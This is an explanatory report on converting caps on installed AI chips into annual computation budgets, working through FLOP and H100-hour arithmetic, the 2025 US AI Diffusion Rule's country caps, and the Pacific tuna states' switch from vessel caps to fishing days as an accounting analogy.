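# Converting Caps on Installed AI Chips into Budgets of Computation Used

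## Installed chips, computation used and the units that connect them

An installed-chip cap limits the total capacity of artificial intelligence (AI) chips that a state or company may have at any moment. A computation budget limits how much computation it may use over a stated accounting period, such as a month or a year. Because the cap applies to a stock and the budget to a flow, comparing them requires a conversion. No known international agreement sets a national budget of computation used, so the conversion rests on arithmetic and some choices about what to count.

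### Chips, clusters and the case for limiting them

AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reserve the term for high-end data-centre chips. Policy writers most often use Nvidia's H100 as a yardstick. A cluster is any group of chips that works as a single system, usually thousands of them in one place because communication over distance wastes time. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate a facility drawing 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s.

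Developers use these clusters for training and for inference. In training, the chips process a large amount of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference means running the trained model, for instance to answer a user's question, and an operator can run many copies at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that passing one token (a short piece of text) forward through a model takes about two operations per parameter. Training adds a backward pass that takes about four more, for a total of about six. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent less than a quarter of their research and development computing budget on final training runs.

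States that want to influence AI have a practical reason to start with chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to take back, whereas a chip is a physical object that its owner can deny to others. Large clusters can also be detected and their capacity measured, and only a few firms can make the most advanced chips.

Export controls and treaty proposals restrict AI hardware for different reasons. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, gives a military reason, which is that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. The Bureau extended its aim in a later rule to the worldwide spread of large clusters. Most treaty proposals aim to prevent catastrophic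 risk from the most capable models, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that these proposals also rely largely on control of hardware. They note that drafters can state a threshold as a total of computation or as a processing speed. Because these are different kinds of quantity, a limit on one does not fix the other.

### Rates and amounts

Computation, like energy, can be measured as an amount or as a rate. A heater that draws energy at a rate of one kilowatt uses one kilowatt-hour in an hour. For computation, the basic unit of amount is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. The rate is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. An H100 has a peak rate of about 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, the number format that most published calculations assume.

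The term "FLOP-hour" confuses a rate with an amount. A FLOP is already an amount of computation, so multiplying it by an hour gives nothing useful. A kilowatt-hour is a sensible unit of energy because the kilowatt is a rate, and multiplying a rate by a time gives an amount. People who write "FLOP-hour" generally mean a rate of one FLOP/s sustained for an hour, which comes to 3,600 FLOP. In a legal text, a budget of 10²⁶ "FLOP-hours" could therefore be read as either 10²⁶ FLOP or 3,600 times as much.

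Researchers have a sound unit of this type, the petaflop-day. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) defines it as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 86,400 seconds, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 running at its peak for a day does almost exactly that much. The H100-hour is even more convenient for policy, because an inspector can count it without knowing anything about the model on the chip. One H100-hour is one H100, or the same capacity in other chips, held or used for one hour.

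### The conversion identity

The amount of computation that a stock of chips performs over a period is

C = N × P × T × u × e

where

- C is the computation done, in FLOP;
- N is the number of chips;
- P is the peak rate of one chip, in FLOP/s;
- T is the length of the period, in seconds;
- u is occupancy, the share of available chip-hours in which the chips are running a job;
- e is efficiency, the share of a busy chip's peak rate that does useful model computation.

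An installed-chip cap fixes at most N × P. The other three terms depend on the length of the period, how the owner schedules work, and how good the software is.

European law already contains a similar formula. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to estimate the computation used for a single model by multiplying the number of chips by the duration of use, the peak rate and a single average for utilisation. If the number of chips changes, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. In one example, the Commission multiplies 370,000 H100-hours by 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50% to get 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

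A single utilisation figure is adequate for one training run, because the developer has reserved the chips for that job and occupancy is close to one. It is too coarse for a whole country, because chips that sit idle for half the year can have the same average utilisation as chips that run inefficient software all year. But the owner of the idle chips could double their output immediately by switching them on.

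*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), a paper by Google engineers, makes a similar separation for the company's own AI chips, TPUs. It divides performance into scheduling, runtime and program parts. For training jobs, the scheduling part is the share of time in which all the chips a job needs are available at once. The runtime part covers losses from slow data loading or inefficient saving of progress, and the program part measures how well the code uses the chip. Scheduling corresponds roughly to u and the program part to e. Runtime losses could be counted in either, but putting them in e is simplest because a chip waiting for data in the middle of a job is unavailable to anyone else.

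One H100 running for one hour at 16-bit precision has a peak capacity of about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds). At 40% efficiency, it yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The rest is lost while the chip waits for data or other chips, or is used for operations that do not count as part of the model's own computation.

### How efficient training runs are

The 40% is a round working value, and published figures vary widely around it. The usual measure is model FLOP utilisation, which *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) defines as the observed rate of model computation divided by the combined peak rate of all the chips. At the high end, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a measured average of 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100 in research-scale training runs, or 56% of peak. It also cites an estimate that large matrix multiplications, the operation the chip is best at, reach no more than about 794 trillion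 FLOP/s in practice, which puts a realistic ceiling on e at around 80%.

At the low end, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% for steady-state operation during pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The average over all executed steps, including the slow warm-up after each restart, was 18%. The run used Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which have a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s.

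Model size explains part of such gaps. A larger model has to be split across more chips, which must exchange results, and some chips sit idle at the start and end of each batch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the loss from communication at 10–15% on 64 chips and the loss from idle time at 15–25% in a typical four-stage arrangement. Careless placement can cause larger losses, as assigning a job to machines at random on a 512-chip cluster can slow it by a factor of two or three.

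By peak rate, a B300 is worth about 2.3 H100s. But at the measured 21% of peak, it delivered about 470 trillion FLOP/s, less than each H100 delivered in the *Deep Ignorance* runs. The runs used different models and software, so the comparison doesn't establish how the chips themselves differ, but it does show that N × P is a loose guide to output.

The same spread appears when the identity is used in reverse, to convert a known amount of computation into chip time. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that pretraining the open language model Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 3.4 million H100-hours at 56% efficiency, 4.7 million at 40% and 10.5 million at 18%.

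### Precision, TPP and the H100-equivalent

Peak rate also depends on numerical precision, the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less data traffic, so the chip can process more of them per second. An H100's peak rate roughly doubles, to about 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, when it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. A limit in FLOP/s is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a precision.

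US export controls account for differences in bit length by using total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. An H100 has a peak rate of about 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is about 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. At 8 bits, the rate doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP is the same.

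The Bureau gives the example of a threshold of 4,800, which a chip meets with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score applies. The score uses rates for dense matrices, not the higher rates that some chips reach by skipping zeros. TPP is a rate weighted by precision, so it measures use only when multiplied by time.

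Developers gain less than the theoretical doubling at 8 bits. In tests on consumer and workstation chips, *LLMQ* (2025) found that 8-bit training ran about 50% faster than 16-bit training for sufficiently large models. As an illustration, if the same speedup held for an H100 at 40% efficiency, an hour would yield 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 1.4 × 10¹⁸. Efficiency would then be 60% against the 16-bit peak, which *CCL-Bench 1.0* uses as its denominator, or 30% against the 8-bit peak. The identity gives the right answer with either figure, provided that P and e refer to the same precision; mixing precisions produces an error of a factor of two.

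An H100-equivalent expresses any chip as a number of H100s with the same peak rate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count the chips available to Chinese firms, divides each chip's peak rate at 8 bits by that of the H100. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but runs no faster at 8 bits would count as half an H100 by this method, even though its TPP would equal the H100's.

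Peak rate also leaves out memory. Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market with little arithmetic power but a lot of memory bandwidth (the speed at which data moves between memory and processor). ChinaTalk acknowledges that the H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100 by peak rate, though it is arguably better for inference (running finished models). An H100-hour is therefore a fair unit for training but a doubtful one for inference.

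### Three denominations for one budget

Drafters can define a budget in three ways, depending on how many of the identity's factors they include. Chip-hours held (N × T, with the time in hours) count every hour in which the owner has the chip, busy or not. Multiplying by u counts only busy hours, and multiplying further by P and e gives the operations done. The table applies each measure to 100,000 H100s over a year of 8,760 hours. The 70% occupancy and 40% efficiency are illustrative assumptions, not estimates for real fleets.

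| Denomination | Formula | One year of 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours held | N × T | 876 million H100-hours |
| Chip-hours busy | N × T × u | 613 million H100-hours |
| Operations done | N × P × T × u × e | 8.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Chip-hours held are the easiest to check, since an inspector needs only a count of chips and the dates on which they arrived and left. This unit is also the closest to an installed-chip cap, because if the stock never changes, the budget is the cap multiplied by the number of hours in the period. Idle reserves count against the budget, but software improvements are not limited. A budget of busy chip-hours leaves out idle reserves, but the inspector then needs scheduling logs or measurements of power use to tell which chips are working. Neither kind of chip-hour budget limits how efficiently the owner uses the chips. The same busy hours in the table would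 yield 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the Beam run's 18% efficiency and about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the 56% of *Deep Ignorance*.

The number of operations performed is the closest measure of what the budget is meant to limit, but it is also the hardest to audit. The inspector needs either the efficiency of each job or details of the model and its data, which companies guard. Someone must also decide which operations count. The European Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic reduces chip time but not the FLOP count. It lets developers leave out exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data, because its purpose is to classify a single model. A national budget with the same exclusions would miss much of the computation the chips perform.

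Accuracy is another difficulty. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, which is tolerable when deciding whether a model is above or below a threshold. But 30% of the yearly total in the table is 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to pretrain the Apertus model about 39 times.

### Rented chips

Chips are often used by someone other than their owner. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI computing hardware in 2024 and instead rented access to chips in cloud companies' data centres. The user can also be in a different country from the chips, so ChinaTalk's count of China's supply includes both the chips inside China and those abroad that Chinese firms can use remotely.

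This requires distinguishing the host state, where the chips are located, from the renting state, whose company uses them. Suppose a company from one state rents 20,000 H100s in another for 90 days. Under an ordinary installed-chip cap, the chips count toward the host state's total before, during and after the rental, and the renting state's total does not change. Under a computation budget, the parties can assign the use to the renting state, which would use 43.2 million H100-hours of its allowance. They could also count those hours against the host state's budget. If the agreement does not specify which state must count them, both states may report the same hours or neither may.

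## The 2025 US country caps as annual computation budgets

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. It allowed each country in a large middle group a total of 790 million TPP of chips from 2025 through 2027. The annual computation budget that follows from this cap depends on when the chips arrive and when they stop counting.

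No exporter ever had to comply with the cap. The deadline was 15 May 2025, and on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision from Congress's audit office. In early 2026 the US government drafted a replacement and then withdrew it. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* says the draft also limited hardware, with fast approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and talks between governments for clusters of 200,000 or more.

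The US formally rescinded the 2025 rule only in November 2026, in a new rule on renting chips abroad. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the new rule's statement that its predecessor "has never been enforced". The law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) dates the new rule to 19 November. The figures below therefore describe what the 2025 text would have allowed, not what any country did.

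### Who could buy how much

Companies from the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy chips for use in those countries without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. The Bureau continued to presume that it would refuse licences for China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau. The cap applied to all other countries, including India, Poland and Luxembourg. The Bureau would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. A government that gave the US government security assurances could have its cap raised by up to 100%.

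Chips could also reach a middle-group country without counting against its cap. A company that passed a security review could become a "national validated end user", with its own allocation in each country where the Bureau approved it. A separate exception allowed small purchases without a licence.

| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s | Quantity limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences, per country | 790 million for 2025–2027 | 49,900 | Chips licensed or installed since 2025 |
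| The same, with government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 | Chips licensed or installed since 2025 |
| National validated company, per country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Chips installed in a given quarter |
| Small-purchase exception, per buyer | 26.9 million per calendar year | 1,700 | Purchases during the year |

By 2027, one validated company could have held more than six times as much capacity as its host country's cap, and several such companies could operate in the same country. Large cloud companies based in the partner countries could also place up to 7% of their total AI computing power in any one country outside the partner group, and up to 25% outside the group altogether. A budget derived from the 790 million TPP cap therefore covers only the chips bought under ordinary licences, not all the chips in a country.

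### Installed chips or licensed chips

Under the regulation, officials would add up the TPP of all the chips licensed to a country from 2025 onwards, using the purchase orders that exporters had to file with their applications, and compare the running total with the cap of 790 million TPP. On that wording, a chip counted towards the cap as soon as the Bureau of Industry and Security granted the licence, even if it had not yet been installed or made. However, the Bureau called the 790 million TPP a "cumulative installed base", which suggests a limit on the chips in place at any moment.

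In the preamble, the explanatory text before the legal provisions, the Bureau wrote that chips would stop counting toward the total after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". The provision on country caps contains no such sentence, but the provision on validated companies does. Those companies had to report their inventories twice a year, so officials would have known what to subtract. Purchase orders don't record which chips a country later loses.

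The Bureau did not mention retirement in either place. An owner may switch off a working chip because a newer one is cheaper to run. If the owner then sold the old chip or moved it abroad, the preamble would free its room under the cap. If the chip stayed in a storeroom, it is unclear whether that room would be freed, although the words "such as" before the list allow for other causes. The most defensible reading is that the Bureau intended to cap chips installed since 2025, net of losses, but wrote a rule that counts every chip ever licensed.

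Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count toward the cap under either reading. A country that already had 20,000 H100s would have kept 175 million H100-hours a year on top of its allocation, for a total 40% higher than the cap alone implies.

### From 790 million TPP to a yearly budget

The conversion assumes that the country has filled its cap with H100s and keeps them for a full year.

1. Dividing 790 million by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives about 49,900 H100s.
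2. Multiplying by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 437 million H100-hours. This is the budget in chip-hours held.
3. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour, those hours could yield at most 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.
4. With 80% occupancy and 40% efficiency, the country would do about 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP of useful model computation.

The first two steps use only the rule's number, the chip's specification and the calendar, but the fourth depends on how people run the chips. For instance, lowering occupancy to 70% cuts the result to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and estimates of occupancy in real fleets differ by more than this change in occupancy.

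Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A middle-group country at its cap could have done about that much computation in a year. Matching Grok 4's training computation in that time would have taken every chip under the cap, leaving nothing for experiments, failed runs or serving users. With a doubled cap, the country could have matched it in six months.

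The Bureau required licenses for the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, because government experts expected models of that size to make activities that threaten US national security significantly easier. The yearly budget under the country cap is five times that amount. If one developer had held all 49,900 chips in a single cluster, it could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in about 59 days at 40% efficiency. The cap alone would therefore not have kept a country below the licensing threshold, although scattered ownership of the chips probably would have. The Bureau stated a relative aim for the cap, which was to let these countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier".

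The Bureau counted chips by destination, so a company that rented chips in another country used none of its home country's cap. But buyers in partner countries had to certify that they would not, without permission, rent out chips to companies from outside the group for training models above the 10²⁶ threshold. Renters could still use the chips for smaller training runs and inference.

### When chips arrive

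The figure of 437 million H100-hours is correct only if every chip is in place from the first day, and no country could have installed nearly 50,000 chips at once. The table compares that case with one in which the chips arrive at a steady rate over the three years, so that on average half of them are in place. The FLOP figures are again based on an assumed occupancy of 80% and efficiency of 40%.

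| Year | All chips on the first day | Chips arriving evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 437 million H100-hours | 73 million H100-hours |
| 2026 | 437 million H100-hours | 219 million H100-hours |
| 2027 | 437 million H100-hours | 364 million H100-hours |
| Three-year total | 1.31 billion H100-hours | 656 million H100-hours |
| Useful computation | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Both countries comply with the cap throughout and end with the same number of chips, but one has done twice as much computation as the other. The first passes the Grok 4 estimate at the end of 2025, and the second does so only in June 2027. A third country that installed everything on the last day of 2027 would have done almost no computation by then. Replacing the cap with a budget of 1.31 billion H100-hours would therefore give most countries more computation than they could have used under the cap, while a budget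 of 656 million would penalise any country that built early.

The schedule for validated companies can be converted more accurately because the Bureau set a separate limit for each quarter of 2025 and 2026. A company that filled each quarter's allocation immediately would have had 615 million H100-hours available in 2025, 1.71 billion in 2026 and 2.80 billion in 2027, or 5.13 billion in total. Multiplying the final cap by the hours in three years gives 8.41 billion, which is 64% too high.

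### When chips fail

Chip losses affect the three-year total less than arrival dates do. Suppose a country installs its full cap on the first day and 10% of the remaining chips fail at the end of each year, a rate chosen only for illustration. If failed chips stop counting against the cap and the owner replaces them immediately, the three-year total stays at 1.31 billion H100-hours. If failed chips still count, the total falls to 1.18 billion, about 10% less.

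The two counting methods lead to very different limits over a longer period. With replacement, the country can use 437 million H100-hours every year for as long as the cap lasts. Without it, the stock shrinks by a tenth each year, and the original chips provide about 4.4 billion H100-hours over their lifetime. A cap on chips ever licensed therefore sets a finite lifetime budget of computation if nobody renews it, while a cap on installed chips limits only how much the country can use each year. The Bureau left the long-term limit open by setting no allocation beyond 2027 and planning to review the numbers each year.

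If retiring chips freed room under the cap, an owner could also replace old chips with new ones, but the cap would still limit the chips' total TPP. Based on its 16-bit rate alone, one Nvidia B300 would use as much of the cap as about 2.3 H100s. It would use more if its TPP were higher with numbers shorter than 16 bits, because the highest value counts. Replacing chips could save the country electricity or give it the benefit of better memory, but it would not increase peak capacity at 16 bits.

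### A yearly limit on purchases

The Bureau's exception for small purchases limited the hardware a buyer could receive each calendar year. It can be mistaken for a computation budget because both are amounts per year. Each buyer, counted as the ultimate parent company that owns the chips, could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s.

The exception doesn't cap a buyer's stock of chips, because the chips remain when the calendar year ends. A buyer that used the full exception each year would have had 1,700 H100s after the first year, 3,400 after the second and 5,100 after the third. It could also have taken 1,700 on 31 December and another 1,700 the next day.

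The limit also does not fix the amount of computation, because the same purchases provide different amounts depending on when the chips arrive. If the buyer had received its chips on the first day of each year, it would have had 89 million H100-hours available over three years. If they had arrived on the last day of each year, it would have had 45 million.

Any number of eligible buyers in a country could also use the exception. Thirty buyers using it in full would together have received more capacity in one year than the country cap allowed in three years. Officials counted only licensed chips towards the cap, and these shipments needed no licence, so the text appears to leave them out of the national total.

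### The Bureau's reasons and the industry's objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule first by the risk of theft and diversion. It argued that every export of advanced chips or models carries some risk of their reaching a hostile state, and it cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. It also wanted the largest clusters and newest models to spread in stages, so that governments could study the risks of each generation and prepare safeguards before the next one reached more countries. The Bureau set the allocations for validated companies to lag about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

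The Bureau limited hardware because it was concerned with where large clusters were located and where developers stored model weights. It placed no new restrictions on using advanced models over the internet, so a company in a capped country could have sent as many requests as it liked to a model running in the United States. A national computation budget that included such use would have been much broader than the cap the Bureau adopted.

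The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked the government to rethink the rule. Its members, who account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, stood to lose sales, but several of its objections concern accounting and would apply to any cap on installed chips.

The association said the caps made no allowance for replacing failed chips one for one where an existing exception for spare parts did not apply. This reading is more consistent with the running total in the regulation than with the preamble's promise to subtract losses, and it suggests that exporters did not expect to rely on that promise. The association also predicted a rush for licences because the cap was first come, first served. Suppliers would apply early and for more chips than they needed, partly to shut out competitors, and one large cloud company could take a country's whole allocation.

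The association also warned of double counting. A rule issued a day after the Diffusion Rule presumed that most advanced logic wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, were destined for AI data centres. The association said the wafers' TPP could count against the caps repeatedly as they moved between countries for cutting, packaging and testing. The Diffusion Rule exempted shipments for development, production and storage from the country caps, which should have removed much of this problem. But it did not exempt shipments for repair and refurbishment, and the association said companies would need separate licences for these.

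The Semiconductor Industry Association also criticized the size of the caps. India and Luxembourg received the same allocation, which works out at about 0.3 H100-hours a year for each Indian and more than 600 for each Luxembourger. Some members had seen the TPP of their products rise almost fourfold in two years, so the association considered the 26.9 million TPP exception already outdated. This last point is weaker as an objection to the unit, because a limit in TPP is supposed to allow fewer chips as each chip gets faster. The association was really disputing whether the permitted capacity should grow with ordinary demand.

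Its broadest warning was that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. Nvidia and AMD made the same argument, as ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported, and the European Commission complained that the rule gave dozens of countries second-tier status. If buyers in a capped country had switched to chips outside US jurisdiction, the Bureau would not have counted those chips, and the country's recorded stock would have stayed below 790 million TPP while its actual computation kept rising.

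## How Pacific tuna states replaced a vessel cap with fishing days

The US never enforced its country caps, so there is no evidence from them of how states behave under a limit. There is evidence from a tuna fishery managed by a group of Pacific island states, the Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA). The PNA first capped the number of tuna vessels they licensed, and in December 2007 they began to limit fishing days per year instead. Replacing a cap on installed chips with a budget of chip-hours would be a similar change.

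The parties are the Federated States of Micronesia, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, the Solomon Islands and Tuvalu. The vessels are purse seiners, which surround a school of tuna with a net and draw it closed at the bottom. Most belong to foreign companies that pay for access.

### From vessels to days

The Pacific tuna states capped vessels under the Palau Arrangement, which they adopted in 1992 and which took effect in November 1995, according to ECOLEX's entry *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Purse Seine Fishery* (1992). *Vessel Day Scheme*, a presentation published by the eastern Pacific's tuna commission (IATTC), gives the limit as 205 vessels. The founding rules of the fishing-day scheme, PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Purse Seine Fishery* (2005), include a list of vessel places by fleet,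 revised in May 2006. The United States had 40 places, Japan 35, Taiwan 33, and domestic or locally based operators 52. Fleets were using 171 of the 205 places, and the US fleet filled 13 of its 40.

At most, 205 vessels could spend 74,825 days a year at sea (205 × 365). *Catch and Effort Data Summaries* (2026), from the Pacific Community (SPC), which provides the region's fisheries science, and the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), estimates that vessels fished 32,112 days in the eight states' ocean zones in 2006, or 43% of that maximum. The fleets could not have reached the maximum, because vessels also need time in port and fish in other waters. But they could have fished a good deal more without adding vessels, just as the owner of a capped stock of chips can raise occupancy.

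The Vessel Day Scheme also changed who holds the fishing rights. The old cap reserved most places for particular foreign fleets, whereas the scheme gives fishing days to the coastal states, which sell them. *Recent developments in Pacific tuna fisheries*, a law paper on the scheme, notes that foreign fleets had long benefited most from the region's tuna and that the change met resistance. For rented chips, the equivalent change would be to move the allowance from the user's state to the host state.

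Under a separate regional arrangement, a vessel licensed by one party can also fish in the zones of the others. The current rules, PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Fishery as Amended* (2025), count days fished in another party's zone against the vessel's home state, not the host state. They also set the order in which a vessel uses days it holds from several sources. An agreement on computation could copy this directly, since the parties need only decide in advance which state's budget each rented chip-hour counts against.

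### Dividing the total

Each year the parties agree on a maximum number of fishing days across all their zones, after considering scientific and economic advice. Under the 2005 rules, the previous year's total stayed in force if they failed to agree. They set aside two pools of days, one for vessels under the regional arrangement and one for US vessels fishing under a treaty, each based on the fleet's average use over seven years. They then divided the remainder by formula. Half of a state's share depended on how much of the skipjack and yellowfin tuna lived in its waters, averaged over ten years, and half on how many of the days fished over seven years were spent there.

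Allocating days based on past fishing gave states a reason not to sell them to each other. The Icelandic consultancy Hagrannsoknir completed an independent review of the scheme for the PNA in October 2014. It found that a state that sold days to a neighbour risked a smaller allocation in later years, while the buyer could expect a larger one. States therefore had a reason to sell all their days to fishing companies for use in their own waters, even if a neighbour with better fishing grounds could have got a higher price. By then, the weight on past fishing had risen from 50% to 60%, and a state could choose 100%. The reviewers recommended fixed long-term shares. The parties now keep their allocation method confidential.

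A computation budget divided among states according to past use would have the same defect. A state with idle chips could protect its future share by running them on work of little value.

### Carry-over and transfers

The original accounting period was three years. A state could move up to 100% of its days between years of the same period, forwards or backwards, if it had not used them. Read literally, this rule let a state with 1,000 days a year use 3,000 in one year and none in the other two. A state could move only up to 30% of its days from one period to the next. But a new three-year period began every year, so any two consecutive years shared a period and the 30% limit restricted almost nothing.

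PNA (2010) reported the accounts for 2009, the scheme's second year, to the regional fisheries commission. The table shows three of the eight states and the totals.

| | Days allotted for 2009 | Carried over | Used | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papua New Guinea | 8,361 | 563 | 7,764 | 1,160 |
| Marshall Islands | 2,725 | 2,242 | 456 | 4,511 |
| Nauru | 1,418 | 59 | 1,507 | −30 |
| All eight states | 29,713 | 8,607 | 23,309 | 15,011 |
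| Regional arrangement | 3,907 | – | 3,435 | 472 |
| US treaty fleet | 3,004 | – | 7,447 | −4,443 |
| Total | 36,624 | 8,607 | 34,191 | 11,040 |

Fishing days carried over from the first year raised the number available in 2009 by almost a quarter. At the end of 2009, the eight states still held 15,011 unused days, about half a year's allocation, which they could have used in a single later year of heavy fishing. When they reported this figure, they also announced a hard limit of 28,469 days and an end to transfers between years. The current rules still ban these transfers and count days over a single calendar year. With AI chips, generous carry-over would let a state save up unused computation for one very large training run.

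States can still trade days with each other. They have until 31 January to report a transfer for the previous year, so a state that has used too many days can still acquire a neighbour's unused ones. If an excess remains, the state loses days from its next year's allocation. It loses the same number of days if the excess is under 100, and 120% of the excess if it is 100 or more. An excess of 1,000 days therefore reduces the next year's allocation by 1,200 days.

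### Vessel length

A large vessel can catch more in a day than a small one, so the scheme charges by length:

- a vessel under 50 metres uses up half a day for each day it fishes;
- a vessel of 50 to 80 metres uses up one day;
- a vessel over 80 metres uses up a day and a half.

With an allowance of 300 days, an 81-metre vessel could fish for 200 days and a 79-metre vessel for all 300. The PNA reviewers had information that owners were building new vessels just short of 80 metres, and they called the length classes "somewhat arbitrary". They wanted each vessel to have its own efficiency value instead, revised every year from its catch record.

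The H100-equivalent serves the same purpose for chips. It is a finer measure because it rises in proportion to a chip's peak rate, with no thresholds for a designer to stay just below. But manufacturers can still improve features it doesn't measure. For example, a chip with a given peak rate can have faster memory, just as a tuna vessel of a given length can have a bigger hold.

### Which days count

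The scheme presumes that a licensed vessel in a state's zone is fishing, and counts the day as a fishing day unless someone claims it as a non-fishing day. Searching for tuna counts as fishing, even if the crew never puts the net in the water. Under the 2005 rules, the coastal state made this claim by reporting that the vessel would be present without fishing, and the claim failed if the crew had not completely stowed the gear.

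The 2025 rules accept more reasons for not counting a day as a fishing day, including bad weather, breakdowns, net repairs, refuelling, emergencies, search and rescue, and sailing to port with a full catch. A vessel can also claim days in transit, but it has to give notice of its route, stow its gear and keep a straight course at a steady speed. If it fishes along the way, every day of the transit counts as a fishing day. Operators have to submit their electronic catch records before filing claims, which are due by the 15th of the following month. A tracking device reports each vessel's position at least once an hour, up from every four hours in the original rules.

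States have argued more about claims for non-fishing days than about the length classes. In 2012 some states interpreted non-fishing days too generously, according to official documents that the PNA reviewers cited, and the problem continued in 2013. A generous state gains because companies pay more for a day if fewer of their days at sea count. If a state sells 100 days and counts only those on which vessels fish, the vessels may spend 150 days at sea, and a stricter neighbour will have trouble selling its days at the same price. The reviewers thought the choice of definition mattered little as long as every state applied the same one, and they suggested days at sea as the simplest.

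This is the choice between counting all the hours that chips are held and counting only the hours they are busy. A state that hosts data centres and sells computing time abroad would have the same reason to accept doubtful claims that chips were idle, under maintenance or waiting for repair. Counting every hour held would remove disputes over whether chips were in use.

The crews' records were also unreliable. Hamer and Teears (2026), two SPC scientists, report in *Examining Indicators of Effort Creep in the WCPO Purse Seine Fishery* that since about 2010 crews have increasingly logged searching time as transit, so fishing days estimated from logbooks have been too low. They now estimate fishing days from each vessel's satellite position and speed. These estimates are somewhat higher than the scheme's own count, but closer to it than the logbook estimates. A chip inspector would likewise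 do better to rely on power or network measurements than on the operator's description of a job.

### Whether the limits held

In 2009 the combined use of 34,191 days was below the total allocation of 36,624, but only because several states had left so many days unsold. The US fleet used two and a half times its nominal allocation, which broke no rule because its treaty limited the number of vessels, not their days. The parties have since begun counting US vessels' days as well. A treaty annex before the New Zealand Parliament makes 2,720 days per licensing period available to the vessels' owners in the scheme's waters outside Kiribati, and 500 in Kiribati.

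The PNA reviewers reported that some states did not close their zones when their days ran out in 2012. Overruns in 2013 were relatively minor. The reviewers estimated that exceeding the best total by 5% would cost the states a combined total of only about $1.5 million a year in fees, and exceeding it by 10% would cost about $13 million. They were more worried that persistent cheating would break up the coalition.

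The limit also rose. In 2010 the parties described it as holding fishing at the 2004 level, but the commission's later measures refer to the 2010 level, which was 46% higher by SPC and WCPFC's figures (44,158 days against 30,209). States that expect a future limit on fishing or chip use to depend on their recent use would have a reason to use more before negotiators choose the base year.

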